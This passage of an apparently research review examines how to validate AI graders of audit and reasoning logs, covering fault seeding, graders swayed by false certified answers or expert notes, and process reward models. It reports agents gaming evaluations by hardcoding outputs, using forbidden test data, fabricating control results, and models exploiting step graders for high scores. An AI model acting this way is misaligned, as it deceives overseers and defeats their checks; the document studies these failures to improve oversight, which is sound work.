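| Errors reported per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Reported errors that matched a planted one | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer, out of 36 | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The assisted reviewers found 14 times as many planted errors as the unassisted reviewers, but each still missed about 90%. The groups were very small. Because the researchers barred the unassisted reviewers from using AI tools, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of this grader from that of the log or of AI help in general. An ordinary coding assistant might have helped the unassisted reviewers find more errors.

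### Estimating how many faults remain

Planted faults can also help estimate how many natural faults a log contains, a method known as fault seeding. Suppose a developer plants 20 faults in a log. A grader catches 15 of them and also finds 9 natural faults, which a human confirms. If both kinds are equally easy to catch, the grader has found 75% of the natural faults too, and the estimated total is

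9 ÷ (15/20) = 12.

About three natural faults would then remain undiscovered. If natural faults are only half as easy to catch, the grader finds 37.5% of them, and the estimated total doubles to 24.

| How easy natural faults are to catch, compared with planted ones | Share caught | Estimated total | Still undiscovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally easy | 75% | 12 | 3 |
| Half as easy | 37.5% | 24 | 15 |
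| One tenth as easy | 7.5% | 120 | 111 |

We can't tell from the counts which row is right. Chance also adds a lot of uncertainty. With 15 of 20 planted faults caught, a 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 51% to 91%, so even the first row is compatible with anything from 10 to 18 natural faults. Planting more faults would narrow that interval, but it wouldn't make the planted faults any more like natural ones.

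The reported natural faults also have to be real. If three of the nine were false alarms, the first estimate would fall from 12 to 8. In the study by Queen and colleagues, 19 of the 33 errors reported by assisted reviewers matched no planted error. Some of these may be genuine mistakes in the paper. The catch rate was only 3.5 out of 36, so two confirmed natural errors from one reviewer would imply about 21 in the whole paper.

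### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Planted errors often don't resemble natural ones. The errors that Queen and colleagues planted misrepresented what the agents had done, while the natural faults they describe were in the research itself. In one run, an agent downloaded test data it had been told to avoid. In another, the agent was supposed to group related genes but sorted them by the first letters of their names, which produced meaningless groups and compromised the conclusion. A report could describe that analysis accurately, so a grader that only compared the report with the log would pass it. Finding the fault takes some knowledge of biology.

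Audits probably have the same problem. Changing a 9 to an 11 in a finished report is easy, and a program can find the change by recounting. In a natural fault, the auditor might mistake the target's role-play for a sincere statement and then build four more probes on that reading. Planted faults can be made more realistic by inserting them early and letting the auditor continue, so that later steps depend on them. Another way is to collect faults that human experts have found in real logs and recreate them in other logs.

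A single catch rate also hides differences between kinds of fault. Du and colleagues tested another grader on 60 short passages of reasoning. It correctly classified 11 of 12 logical contradictions, but only 6 of 12 passages in which the agent's actions didn't match its stated reasoning. The samples are small, but the results suggest that fault seeding should use a separate catch rate for each kind of fault. Otherwise, if a grader is better at catching the planted kinds than other kinds, a log will look cleaner than it is.

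### Probes that were never run

The auditor never gave the coding assistant tests that were difficult but correct, so it couldn't distinguish cheating from correcting bad tests. Replaying every tool call in the auditor's log and checking every quotation wouldn't reveal this gap. Swapping the evidence wouldn't reveal it either, because the auditor has no results from such tests to swap.

A list of probes drawn up in advance helps identify any that the auditor planned but then dropped. Changing the auditor's background material can help identify probes it never thought of. For example, if an auditor runs a much more revealing test after reading a benchmark's abstract, its earlier audits probably lacked that test.

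Developers can also plant an omission by deleting a useful control, and every mention of it, from a log. They then check whether the step grader notices that something is missing. This gives them a step label for a missing probe, and such labels are otherwise hard to get. But developers can only delete probes that somebody thought of, so a good result is little evidence that the grader would notice the absence of probes nobody has imagined. Fault seeding doesn't cover those either. If a grader can't catch a kind of fault at all, it will find no faults of that kind, seeded or real, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

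## Can a language model find a faulty step behind a correct answer?

Planted faults often differ from natural ones, so a grader that catches planted faults may still do badly on real logs. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing graders on mistakes that models made on their own, but someone has to find those mistakes first. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested graders this way in physics in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*.

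### Labelling 237 physics solutions

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote solutions with numbered steps to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. The researchers gave each of the 237 solutions two labels: whether the final answer was correct, and which step, if any, contained the first false statement. Trying an approach and dropping it didn't count as an error, but a false claim made along the way did. A missing justification counted only if it led to a false statement.

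Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 separately labelled all 237 and revised its labels in a debate with GPT-5.5. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In the final labels, 130 solutions had a correct answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but an error in the reasoning. The researchers call these 24 the critical set, because a grader that checks only final answers will pass all of them.

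In a pilot to test the labelling scheme, six people labelled the same 18 solutions. Pairs agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the answer was correct and 85.9% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact step with the error only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. In the main study, the faulty step from the AI debate matched the physicists' choice in 51.4% of the cases where both gave one, compared with about 15% expected by chance.

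A grader's choice may therefore be reasonable even when it differs from the labelled step. The labels are also least reliable in the critical set, where the lead author decided 16 of the 24 labels.

### What a certified answer improves

Eight language models then acted as graders. Each had to decide whether a solution contained an error and, if so, name the first false step. In the first, blind condition, the grader saw only the problem and the solution. In the second, it also saw the reference answer, with a warning that nobody had verified it. In the third, the researchers certified the answer as correct but reminded the grader that a correct answer can follow from false steps. In the fourth, the grader gave a blind verdict first and could revise it after seeing the certified answer.

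| What the grader saw | Balanced accuracy | Exact first false step found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No answer | 63.7% | 26.1% |
| Unverified answer | 71.2% | 29.1% |
| Certified answer | 79.6% | 37.9% |
| Certified answer after a blind verdict | 78.3% | 41.8% |

Certification seems to make the graders much better, but a rule that reads no reasoning and only flags answers that differ from the certified one has a higher balanced accuracy than the graders' average in any condition. The rule catches the 83 wrong answers, misses the 24 critical solutions and raises no false alarms. Its sensitivity is therefore 83/107, or 78%, its specificity is 100%, and its balanced accuracy is 88.8%.

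The graders' improvement also came from solutions with wrong answers, where certification raised the share they flagged by 29.9 percentage points. On the critical set, the share flagged changed by −8.3 points (95% interval −19.6 to +3.0), so there is no evidence that certification helped there, and it may have hurt. When Yeadon and colleagues looked only at solutions with correct answers, balanced accuracy was 58.6% without the answer and 59.7% with it, not far above chance.

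These averages cover very different graders. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of all solutions in the blind condition, for a balanced accuracy of 52.5%. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best grader in the study, reached 84.4% and flagged only about 4% of the clean solutions, so its flags were informative. Even so, the published rates imply that it flagged fewer than half of the critical solutions, so it missed most of the errors behind correct answers.

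### Most of the hidden errors were harmless

The 24 errors are a poor sample of the faults that matter most in an audit. In eight solutions, the model corrected the error or made it in a line of reasoning it later dropped. Seven errors were in side remarks that the answer didn't need. Another seven were mistakes in calculation or algebra that left the answer unchanged. In one of these, the model included the same wrong factor twice, and it cancelled out because it could only be 1 or −1.

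Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One question asked whether a mute on a violin bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model wrote that the amplitude falls and answered "lowers". The frequency does fall, but for a different reason. The other question asked how many values in a series lie below 14. The model wrote that two of the values were equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so its count was still correct.

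Two cases are too few to show how well graders detect this kind of failure. In the physics study, 24 of the 154 correct answers (16%) had flawed reasoning, compared with about half in the competition mathematics study by Guo and colleagues. The mathematicians applied a stricter standard, and the physics study used newer models.

### Swapping the certificate

Critical solutions and wrong-answer solutions differ in more than their answers, so comparing them can't prove that graders rely on the certificate. Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept each solution fixed and changed only the answer they certified. Seven of the eight graders took part.

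In the first test, the researchers took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told the graders that each solution's answer was certified correct. The graders flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when given no answer. The false certificate also made graders drop errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a grader had named the exact false step when given no answer. Graders passed 2 of these cases when the true answer was certified and 98 when the wrong answer was certified.

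In the second test, the researchers took 50 clean solutions and certified a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 58.0 points. In 165 of the 199 new false alarms, the grader blamed a step in the middle of the solution, although only the certificate had changed. A human reading these reports might well believe such specific criticism.

This also happened to the best blind graders. When the wrong answer was certified as correct, Fable 5's flag rate on the erroneous solutions fell from 83.3% to 19.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 84.1% to 26.8%. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), an earlier paper with the same lead author, describes a similar effect in marking. When the researchers supplied a false model solution, some fully correct responses got zero marks from all five models.

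There is some reason to rely on a certificate, because a solution that reaches a correct answer is less likely to contain an error. But certificates are sometimes wrong even when nobody tampers with them. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from the benchmark and judged 16 of the official answers to be incorrect or physically defective. In an auditing game, the certificate is wrong when the training meant to plant a behaviour has failed.

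### Graders that can investigate for themselves

The physics graders could only read, but a grader with tools can rerun a test or open a database. That should make it less dependent on other people's opinions. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounded but Not Immune* with four language models that judged whether AI agents had completed tasks such as fixing software or moving a database. The judges had the full log and could inspect the finished work.

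Each judge assessed each run three times without a hint and three times with a note that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict from the judge's own. With the note, judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one case, the judge confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 rows of a database but still marked the run as a failure.

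The researchers used another model to compare the runs with and without the note and classify what had gone wrong. In 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge had investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. These judges also changed their verdicts more often when they investigated for longer. The correlation was weak, though, and may arise because harder tasks take longer and leave more room for doubt.

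These tasks are closer to audits than physics problems are, and a step grader may well receive such notes, for example from a cheaper model that screened the log first. Brown and colleagues found that a note asserting a fault swayed one of the judges much more than a note asking it to check for one. A developer who wants a second opinion on a control run should therefore ask the second grader whether the tool returned any results, without saying what the first grader thought.

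### Validating a grader when the verdict is known

Auditing games are an obvious place to validate a step grader, but the physics results show how its score there can mislead. A grader that knows the planted behaviour can score well without reading the steps, by flagging every audit that reached a wrong verdict. It loses most of that ability on a real target, where nobody knows the right verdict.

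The people who label the steps can use the planted answer to see which clues the auditor missed, but the grader under test should not see it. The developer should also report sensitivity separately for audits with wrong verdicts and audits with correct ones, and require the grader to name the faulty step. The developer can also give the grader a false verdict on some of the logs. If the grader's judgement of an otherwise unchanged log changes a lot, the score partly measures reliance on the verdict.

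Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that the people and models that labelled their data could see the reference answer, which may have made subtle errors behind correct answers easier to overlook. A developer could reduce this risk by having some experts label an audit's steps before they learn what the planted behaviour was.

A high catch rate can also mislead if the model flags clean runs just as often. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-service desk with a scripted agent that always follows the rules, then planted a single fault in copies of its runs. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A small language model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. It couldn't have detected any of them, because its input was the same as for the clean run, and it flagged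 the clean runs at the same rate.

Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the clean originals from the flag rate on their faulty copies. For these four kinds of fault, the difference was zero. The same subtraction works for audit logs. If a grader flags 70% of logs with a planted fault and 60% of the same logs without it, only 10 percentage points of the 70% reflect detection.

### Grading one step at a time

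A grader could also work through a log as the audit happens, judging each step before it sees the next. This would let a developer stop a bad audit early, but false alarms add up. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 3% of sound steps. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 sound steps is

1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60%.

To keep that chance at 5%, the grader could wrongly flag at most about 0.17% of sound steps. In practice, a grader's mistakes tend to cluster in particular logs, which would lower the 60% somewhat, but the average number of false alarms per log would still be 0.9.

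Yeadon and colleagues tried this with the physics solutions. Balanced accuracy averaged 61.4%, compared with 63.7% when blind graders saw the whole solution. The graders found the exact false step in 19.6% of faulty solutions, down from 26.1%. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of clean solutions, but it had flagged even more when it saw them whole. Fable 5 raised few false alarms either way. Performance probably also dropped because the graders couldn't see later steps, which can reveal that an earlier one was wrong.

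Checking every step can work much better when the grader has the whole log and a written procedure to compare it with. Mohammadi gave the same small model the full log of each customer-service run and told it to check each step. The model flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged every clean run, so the method depends on the grader's ability.

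These faults were easy to state as rule violations, such as issuing a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. The model did much worse when the fault was an invented promise in the final reply. It flagged one version of the promise every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. This is discouraging for audits, where one of the main faults to look for is a claim in the report that the log doesn't support.

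### When the grader is a program

Expert opinion doesn't affect a program with fixed rules, but the rules may not measure what the developer wants to know. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave AI agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. One of their programs labelled a calculation as verified if the agent sent the same expression to the calculator again.

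Agents often recovered from a bad result without doing this. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3 and the agent carried on with 6, without comment. Agents silently corrected between 10% and 85% of the faults whose effect the researchers could trace, depending on the model. The program recorded no verification in these cases, which was accurate under its rule but is weak evidence of whether the agent had noticed the problem.

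A human reviewer compared the program's verification labels with the logs and agreed with 67 of 81, or 83%. Verification was so rare that a program that never reported any would have agreed with the reviewer on 75. Of the 16 logs in which the program did report verification, the reviewer accepted only four. In most of the other 12, the agent had repeated a calculation for a reason unrelated to checking, such as being stuck in a loop.

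Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.29. Two other people labelled a random sample of logs without seeing the program's labels, and the kappa between them was also 0.29. The low agreement is therefore partly due to the question. In an audit rubric, "Did the auditor verify its result?" would probably cause similar disagreement. A narrower question would be "Did the auditor recount the conversations before it reported the total?"

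Changing the program can also change the results. Adeniji and colleagues used a second program to trace whether a wrong value had affected later steps. After they improved it and reran it on the same logs, the number of faults the program couldn't decide fell from 56 of 155 to 6 for one model. A developer comparing this year's auditor with last year's should first grade both sets of logs with the same version of the grader.

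How often the agents themselves checked results also depended on the task. Three models reran between 41% and 70% of the faulty calculations in the arithmetic problems, but none in a chemistry task with numbers too awkward for mental arithmetic. When a database returned a wrong chemical value, the agents used it in 681 of the 702 cases that the program could decide. An auditor is usually in the same position as the chemistry agents, because it can't work out for itself what the target should have replied. If an auditor checks its tools on easy tasks, that is therefore only weak evidence that it will check them in an audit.

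### Obvious misconduct and subtle error

Graders do much better when they look for blatant cheating. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to improve published machine-learning models for scientific problems. In a pilot, the agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks. For example, some reported results only for a favourable part of the test data or wrote the final outputs directly into the code.

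The researchers then had three models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, audit the logs of those five runs. All 15 reports flagged the gaming, and the researchers confirmed the details by reading the reports. All three models also rated 40 runs from the main experiment as clean. People checked 15 reports with clean verdicts and found nothing to dispute.

This is a useful check on whether a model goes easy on agents from its own family, but a weaker test of sensitivity. The 15 reports cover only five cases, and an auditor that misses one case in five would still catch all five about a third of the time. The auditors' instructions also listed patterns of cheating that mirrored those the researchers had found in the pilot, so the auditors knew roughly what to look for. Zhong and colleagues claim only that the auditors reliably detect "salient" gaming, and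 say they can't rule out subtler behaviour such as a self-serving reading of the task.

Blatant cheating is easier to catch than a reasoning error because it leaves a recognisable action in the log. An auditor that sees an agent open the test data can match that action to a rule without knowing any chemistry. To find the error in the violin solution, a grader has to notice that the argument is about amplitude while the question is about frequency, even though every sentence around the error sounds reasonable.

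Some evidence suggests that graders do judge by how a step sounds. In *C2-Faith* (2026), researchers altered steps in a chain of reasoning and asked a model to spot them. The model was more likely to catch alterations in steps that contained concrete mathematics, such as fractions and sums. The altered steps it wrongly accepted more often contained phrases like "let" and "substitute", and when explaining why it accepted them, the model tended to say that the step followed without testing it.

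Graders also miss subtle misconduct for similar reasons. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports that models overlooked cheating when the user in the log seemed satisfied or when the agent gave a self-aware account of its work. They also tended to excuse cheating as poor engineering. In *EvilGenie* (2025), another test with programming tasks, language models were "highly effective" at detecting cheating. But the researchers could not review every solution the models had cleared, so the number of missed cases is unknown.

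A shortcut may not contain a false step. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly finds a numerical answer by repeatedly halving an interval, when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. The researchers gave a step checker 109 correct solutions that used shortcuts and 117 that didn't. It passed 14.7% of the shortcuts but flagged 53.0% of the other solutions for small slips, so a flag was weak evidence that the model had taken a shortcut. Likewise, an auditor that reads the planted behaviour in a file name and reports this openly has made no false claim, so the grader has to check separately whether the auditor did the investigation that the test was meant to measure.

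### Who grades the grader?

Kirgis and colleagues discuss two objections to log analysis. The first is that if a language model grades the auditor, someone has to grade that model, and then whatever graded it. The second is that reading very long logs with the best models is expensive. They reply that log analysis doesn't have to be perfect to be worth its cost. They also argue that grading is easier than acting. A model that can't carry out a task over thousands of steps may still recognise one particular behaviour in a log. It needs to read the log only a few times, which usually costs less than running more tests.

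The evidence supports the second argument when the question is narrow. The small model in Mohammadi's test could tell whether an agent had skipped an eligibility check, and a developer can confirm that a grader has this ability by testing it on logs with planted faults and on clean logs. The argument is weaker when the grader has to find any error in expert reasoning. In the physics study, graders had to follow the derivation almost as closely as if they were solving the problem, and most did badly when they weren't given the answer.

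Adding a second language model as a grader doesn't necessarily help. Suppose one grader misses 30% of faulty steps and a second reads everything it passed. If the second also misses 30%, but for unrelated reasons, only 9% of the faults get past both. If it misses the same faults as the first, 30% still do. The seven physics graders came from several companies, yet all moved in the same direction when the researchers swapped the certificate, so shared weaknesses are a realistic concern.

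A developer can avoid an endless chain of models checking models by comparing the grader with something other than another model's opinion. A program can count the conversations in a log again, and the developer knows where a planted fault is. Questions that need judgement require held-out human labels. The developer doesn't have to repeat the comparison for every audit, as long as later logs resemble the ones in the test.

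Human labels are less reliable as a final standard than they appear. Physicists in the pilot agreed on the exact false step less than half of the time, though they agreed much more often on whether there was an error at all. A developer can therefore use expert labels to test whether a grader flags the right logs, but should be more cautious about marking the grader wrong when it names a step next to the one an expert chose.

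## Can a step grader be trained with few or no step labels?

The graders in the physics study were general-purpose language models, and most did badly. A developer could instead train a model specifically to grade steps, called a process reward model. After each step, it reads the task and the steps so far and gives a score, such as the probability that the work is still sound. As *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explains, the model doesn't see later steps, because developers also want to use it on unfinished work. They use the scores to pick the best of several attempts, to drop weak attempts early, or as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model practises a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

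### Why human step labels are expensive

Step grading comes from work on mathematics. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on individual steps with feedback on final answers in maths word problems. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human-labelled steps from 75,000 solutions. They found that graders trained on step labels checked solutions better than graders trained on final answers alone.

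Annotators usually stop labelling at the first wrong step. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) follows this practice because it is hard to say whether a step after an error is correct. As a result, few labelled examples show a model noticing and fixing its own mistake.

Labelling the work of tool-using agents takes more expertise. For AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues required annotators to have a computer science degree and a year of experience with language models, tested them first, and had two annotators label every run. Audit steps could take even longer to label, because the annotator may have to read whole conversations with the target. If an expert needed five minutes per step, labelling a set the size of PRM800K would take about 67,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work for one person.

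Researchers have therefore looked for training signals that require few or no step labels. They often test the resulting graders on ProcessBench, a set of about 3,400 maths solutions in which the grader must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the grader's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a grader that never reports an error scores zero. This F1 differs from the one in the DiscoveryAgent study.

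### Scoring a step by what comes after it

Rollout estimation scores steps without a human annotator. A model continues the work from a given step several times, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If 6 of 8 do, the score is 0.75. This estimate is crude, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 97%.

The score measures how promising the position is, and a wrong step can still leave a promising position. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) object in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that a step's score depends on what happens after it, which makes the actual error hard to locate.

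The method is unreliable when the audit verdict is yes/no. Suppose a step reveals nothing about the target and every continuation ends in a guess. Half of the guesses will be right on average, so a worthless step scores about 0.5. With 8 continuations, about one worthless step in seven (37/256) will have at least 6 right guesses and score 0.75 or more. Some versions of the method accept a step if any continuation succeeds, so they would accept a worthless step 255 times out of 256. Open-ended verdicts cause less trouble because guesses are less likely to be right. If a guess matches the planted behaviour only 5% of the time, a worthless step scores about 0.05.

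A faulty step can score higher than an honest one. In the first invented audit, the auditor made up a control result that pointed to the true verdict. Almost every continuation would build on that result and reach the right verdict, so the fabrication would score close to 1. If the auditor had written that the control failed, the question would have stayed open and the score would probably have been lower.

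Rollouts also require knowing the right verdict, which limits them to targets with planted behaviours. They take a lot of compute, since running eight continuations from each of 30 steps means 240 partial audits to grade one log.

Rollout labels can be poor even in mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists two graders built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The one trained on human labels has an average F1 of 56.5 on ProcessBench, and the one trained on rollout labels has 28.9. A newer method that removes some noise from rollout labels reached 61.7 with a different base model.

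### Treating a correct verdict as proof

Other methods learn from a finished attempt and its outcome label, without any continuations. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, use a formula familiar from survival statistics. Let *h*ₜ be the chance that step *t* is the first error, given that all earlier steps were sound. The chance that all *T* steps are sound is

*S* = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*_T).

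For a three-step audit with *h* = 0.02, 0.30 and 0.05, the chance of no error is 0.98 × 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 0.65. The chance that the first error is at step 2 is 0.98 × 0.30 ≈ 0.29. This is most of the 0.35 chance of at least one error, so a reviewer would start at step 2.

The weakness is how the model learns these risks. Zhang and colleagues assume that a correct answer means no step went wrong, so they train the model to raise *S* for every solution with a correct answer. Suppose the auditor fabricated step 2 but still got the verdict right, and the model correctly gave step 2 the highest risk. Training can raise *S* only by lowering the three risks, and it pushes the largest one down hardest. After enough examples like this one, the model will rate fabricated controls as low-risk, even though developers want a step grader in order to catch faulty steps behind correct verdicts.

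This method also needs step labels. For solutions with wrong answers, Zhang and colleagues need to know which step contains the first error, and they take this from an existing dataset whose labels came from rollouts.

Jia and colleagues use only outcome labels, but they explicitly make the same assumption, that a chain of reasoning is correct if and only if every step is correct. Their model estimates the chance of an error after each step, then averages the estimates, giving higher ones more weight. They first tried using just the highest estimate, but the model soon gave meaningful scores only at the last step, which made it an outcome grader. They prove that their training objective favours the true step labels under certain conditions, including the assumption above.

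That assumption often fails. About half of the correct answers in the competition mathematics study had unsound reasoning. In AgentProcessBench, human experts marked between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps in successful runs as wrong, depending on the type of task. Successful customer-service runs averaged 12.6 steps, of which 8.0%, or about one per run, were wrong.

The opposite error occurs when a careful auditor misses a rare flaw by bad luck. The verdict is wrong, so the model has to mark at least one step as faulty, even if every step was sound.

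### Learning to check steps by predicting outcomes

Fan, Cong and colleagues, several of whom also built AgentProcessBench, propose TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision). A language model reads a finished solution, writes out its checks, labels every step and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and no reward for the step labels. The idea is that a model that checks the steps properly will predict outcomes better, so rewarding good predictions should also make careful checking more common.

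In mathematics, this method raised the average F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open-weight model, from 60.3 to 85.2 after training on only 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 79 when the researchers simply asked them to grade, and OpenAI's older o1-mini scored 87.9. The written checks were essential to this gain. A related model improved by 13.9 points when it wrote them, but by only 0.7 when it gave labels alone.

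The gains were smaller on AgentProcessBench, where the share of runs in which the models found the first wrong step rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points, to at most 49.1%. Fan and colleagues explain that agents often fail because they left something out or their exploration led nowhere, so the outcome is weaker evidence about any particular step. They also found that in mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got better at predicting outcomes but worse at finding errors as training continued, possibly because it had learned a shortcut.

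TIPS can work for audits only if checking the steps helps to predict whether the verdict is right. In the earlier example of 100 audits, 60 are sound and reach the right verdict, while the other 40 are unsound and reach the right yes/no verdict half the time. A grader that predicts "correct" every time receives 80 rewards. A grader that spots every unsound audit also receives 80, because its predictions for the 40 unsound ones are right only half the time. Training would therefore not favour the second grader.

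Fan and colleagues state this condition mathematically. The information that the written checks contain about the steps, in bits, is at least

*D* − *E* − *R*,

where *D* is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model writes its checks, *E* is a term that depends on its error rate, and *R* is the uncertainty that would remain even if the soundness of every step were known. In mathematics *R* is usually small. In the yes/no example *D* and *E* are both about 0.72 and *R* is 0.40, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

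A developer could fix much of this by training on equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts. A grader that always predicts "correct" would then earn a reward in 50% of audits, while one that spots every unsound audit and predicts a wrong verdict for it would earn one in 87.5%. It would miss the other 12.5% because those audits are unsound but reach the right verdict by luck. Open-ended verdicts help even without balancing, because they are harder to get right by luck. If unsound audits are right only 5% of the time, the grader that spots them earns 98 rewards out of 100, and the one that always predicts "correct" earns 62.

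### Combining a few step labels with many outcomes

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, keep some human labels and allow for recovery. For each step, their model estimates the chance of a break, which turns sound reasoning into faulty reasoning, and the chance of a repair, which fixes an earlier error. If *v* is the chance that the reasoning was sound before the step, the chance afterwards is

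*v* × (1 − break) + (1 − *v*) × repair.

With the same three risks as before and no repairs in the first two steps, the chance that the work is correct after step 2 is 0.686. If step 3 has a 60% chance of fixing an earlier error, the chance after step 3 is 0.686 × 0.95 + 0.314 × 0.60 ≈ 0.84, instead of 0.65 without repairs. Allowing for repairs suits audits, where an auditor may miscount and then correct the count.

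The researchers trained the model on 20% of PRM800K, plus three solutions with outcome labels for every one with step labels. It scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 58.3 when trained on step labels alone and 56.2 when trained on outcome labels alone. But at picking the best of many answers, the model trained only on outcomes was almost as good as the one trained on both, at 74.2% and 74.4%. A developer who tested a grader only on picking good verdicts would hardly notice that it was much worse at finding errors.

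Gan and colleagues recognise that a correct answer doesn't prove that every step was valid, and they apply the outcome label only to the final state of the reasoning. If an audit reached a correct verdict despite a fabricated control, the model would still wrongly learn either that the fabrication was harmless or that a later step repaired it. To reduce such cases, they used a dataset that a language-model judge had already filtered. In audits, that judge would have to find faults behind correct verdicts, the task at which the physics graders were weakest.

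### Training without any labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, train a step grader without step labels or correct answers. To test whether the first error in a solution is at step 3, they put a plus sign after steps 1 and 2 and a minus sign after step 3, then measure the probability that a language model assigns to those signs. They score about 13 solutions together, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones, and train the grader to choose positions with high scores. Giving every solution the same label, such as "no error", could also produce high scores, so they added a penalty for doing this.

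The grader's F1 ranged from 58.3 on the easiest part of ProcessBench to 39.8 on the hardest. It scored 8 to 13 points higher than the same language model did when grading each solution separately, but it correctly located the error in only 34% to 44% of faulty solutions. When it picked the best of eight answers, accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 60.0% to 60.8% for graders trained with labels.

A developer would still need labels to find out whether such a grader works. Its training signal also comes entirely from a language model's existing judgements, so if that model rates an audit that lacks a control as sound, the training cannot correct the error.

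| Method | Training signal | Average ProcessBench score | Labels needed for training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels | Whether each step is correct | 56.5 | Up to 800,000 step labels |
| Rollouts | Share of continuations that succeed | 28.9 | Correct answers |
| Reasoning-state propagation | Some step labels and many outcomes | 65.8 | 20% of PRM800K, plus outcome labels |
| TIPS | Whether the grader predicts the outcome | 85.2 | 3,200 outcome labels |
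| Unsupervised | A language model's own probabilities | about 48 | None |

The base models differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Before any TIPS training, Qwen3-4B scored 60 to 64, already higher than the older model trained on human labels.

### Graders for data analysis and software

Auditing is closer to data analysis than to mathematics. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested three general process reward models on agents that analyse data files. Using these reward models to pick the best attempt worked no better than taking the most common answer.

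The graders missed silent errors, in which the code runs but the result is wrong. One agent claimed to have drawn a 5.5 km risk zone on a deforestation map. The program printed a message that the image was saved, but the zone wasn't on it. The graders also penalised useful exploration, such as guessing a column name, getting an error and learning from it how the file is organised. An audit grader could make the same mistakes. For example, it could mark a step as correct because the script ran without errors, even though the script dropped half of the target's replies.

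Qiu and colleagues built a grader that can run code to inspect the data and that treats correctable errors differently from irrecoverable ones. Using it to choose among attempts improved results by 7.21% on one benchmark and 11.28% on another. Training the grader took more than 7,000 annotated examples, so a similar grader for audits would probably require many step labels.

Planted faults might supply some step labels. In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) train software agents with a grader that scores intermediate actions against a rubric. They plant bugs in programs and have a language model propose several next actions at each step. A checker with access to the hidden tests and the bug's location picks the action that makes the most progress, and the rejected actions become negative examples for training graders.

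Developers could do something similar with planted behaviours, but the labels would measure progress towards a hidden answer and could penalise reasonable dead ends. The checker also deducts points for repeating a test when the code hasn't changed. That makes sense for fixing software, but an auditor should often repeat a test because the target's replies vary.

### Training auditors against a step grader

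A developer with a good step grader will want to use it to train better auditors. The auditor may then learn to appear careful without being so. It might say it recounted the results when it hadn't, cite log entries that don't support its claims, or avoid probes that could produce confusing results.

In mathematics, models have quickly learned to exploit step graders. Gadetsky and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a step grader's scores as its only reward. When the grader had been trained on human labels, the model began to submit empty or nonsensical answers after about 30 training rounds, and the grader scored them highly. With the unsupervised grader, the model lasted about 100 rounds before it began to write one sensible step and stop. Two maths-specialised models completed their training with the unsupervised grader and showed no signs of exploiting it. The researchers have not fully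 explained why the unsupervised grader was more robust.

An auditor could also learn to stop as early as possible if the developer rewarded it using the survival formula. Under that formula, a one-step audit with a 2% risk of error scores 0.98, while a 30-step audit with the same risk at every step scores about 0.55 (0.98³⁰).

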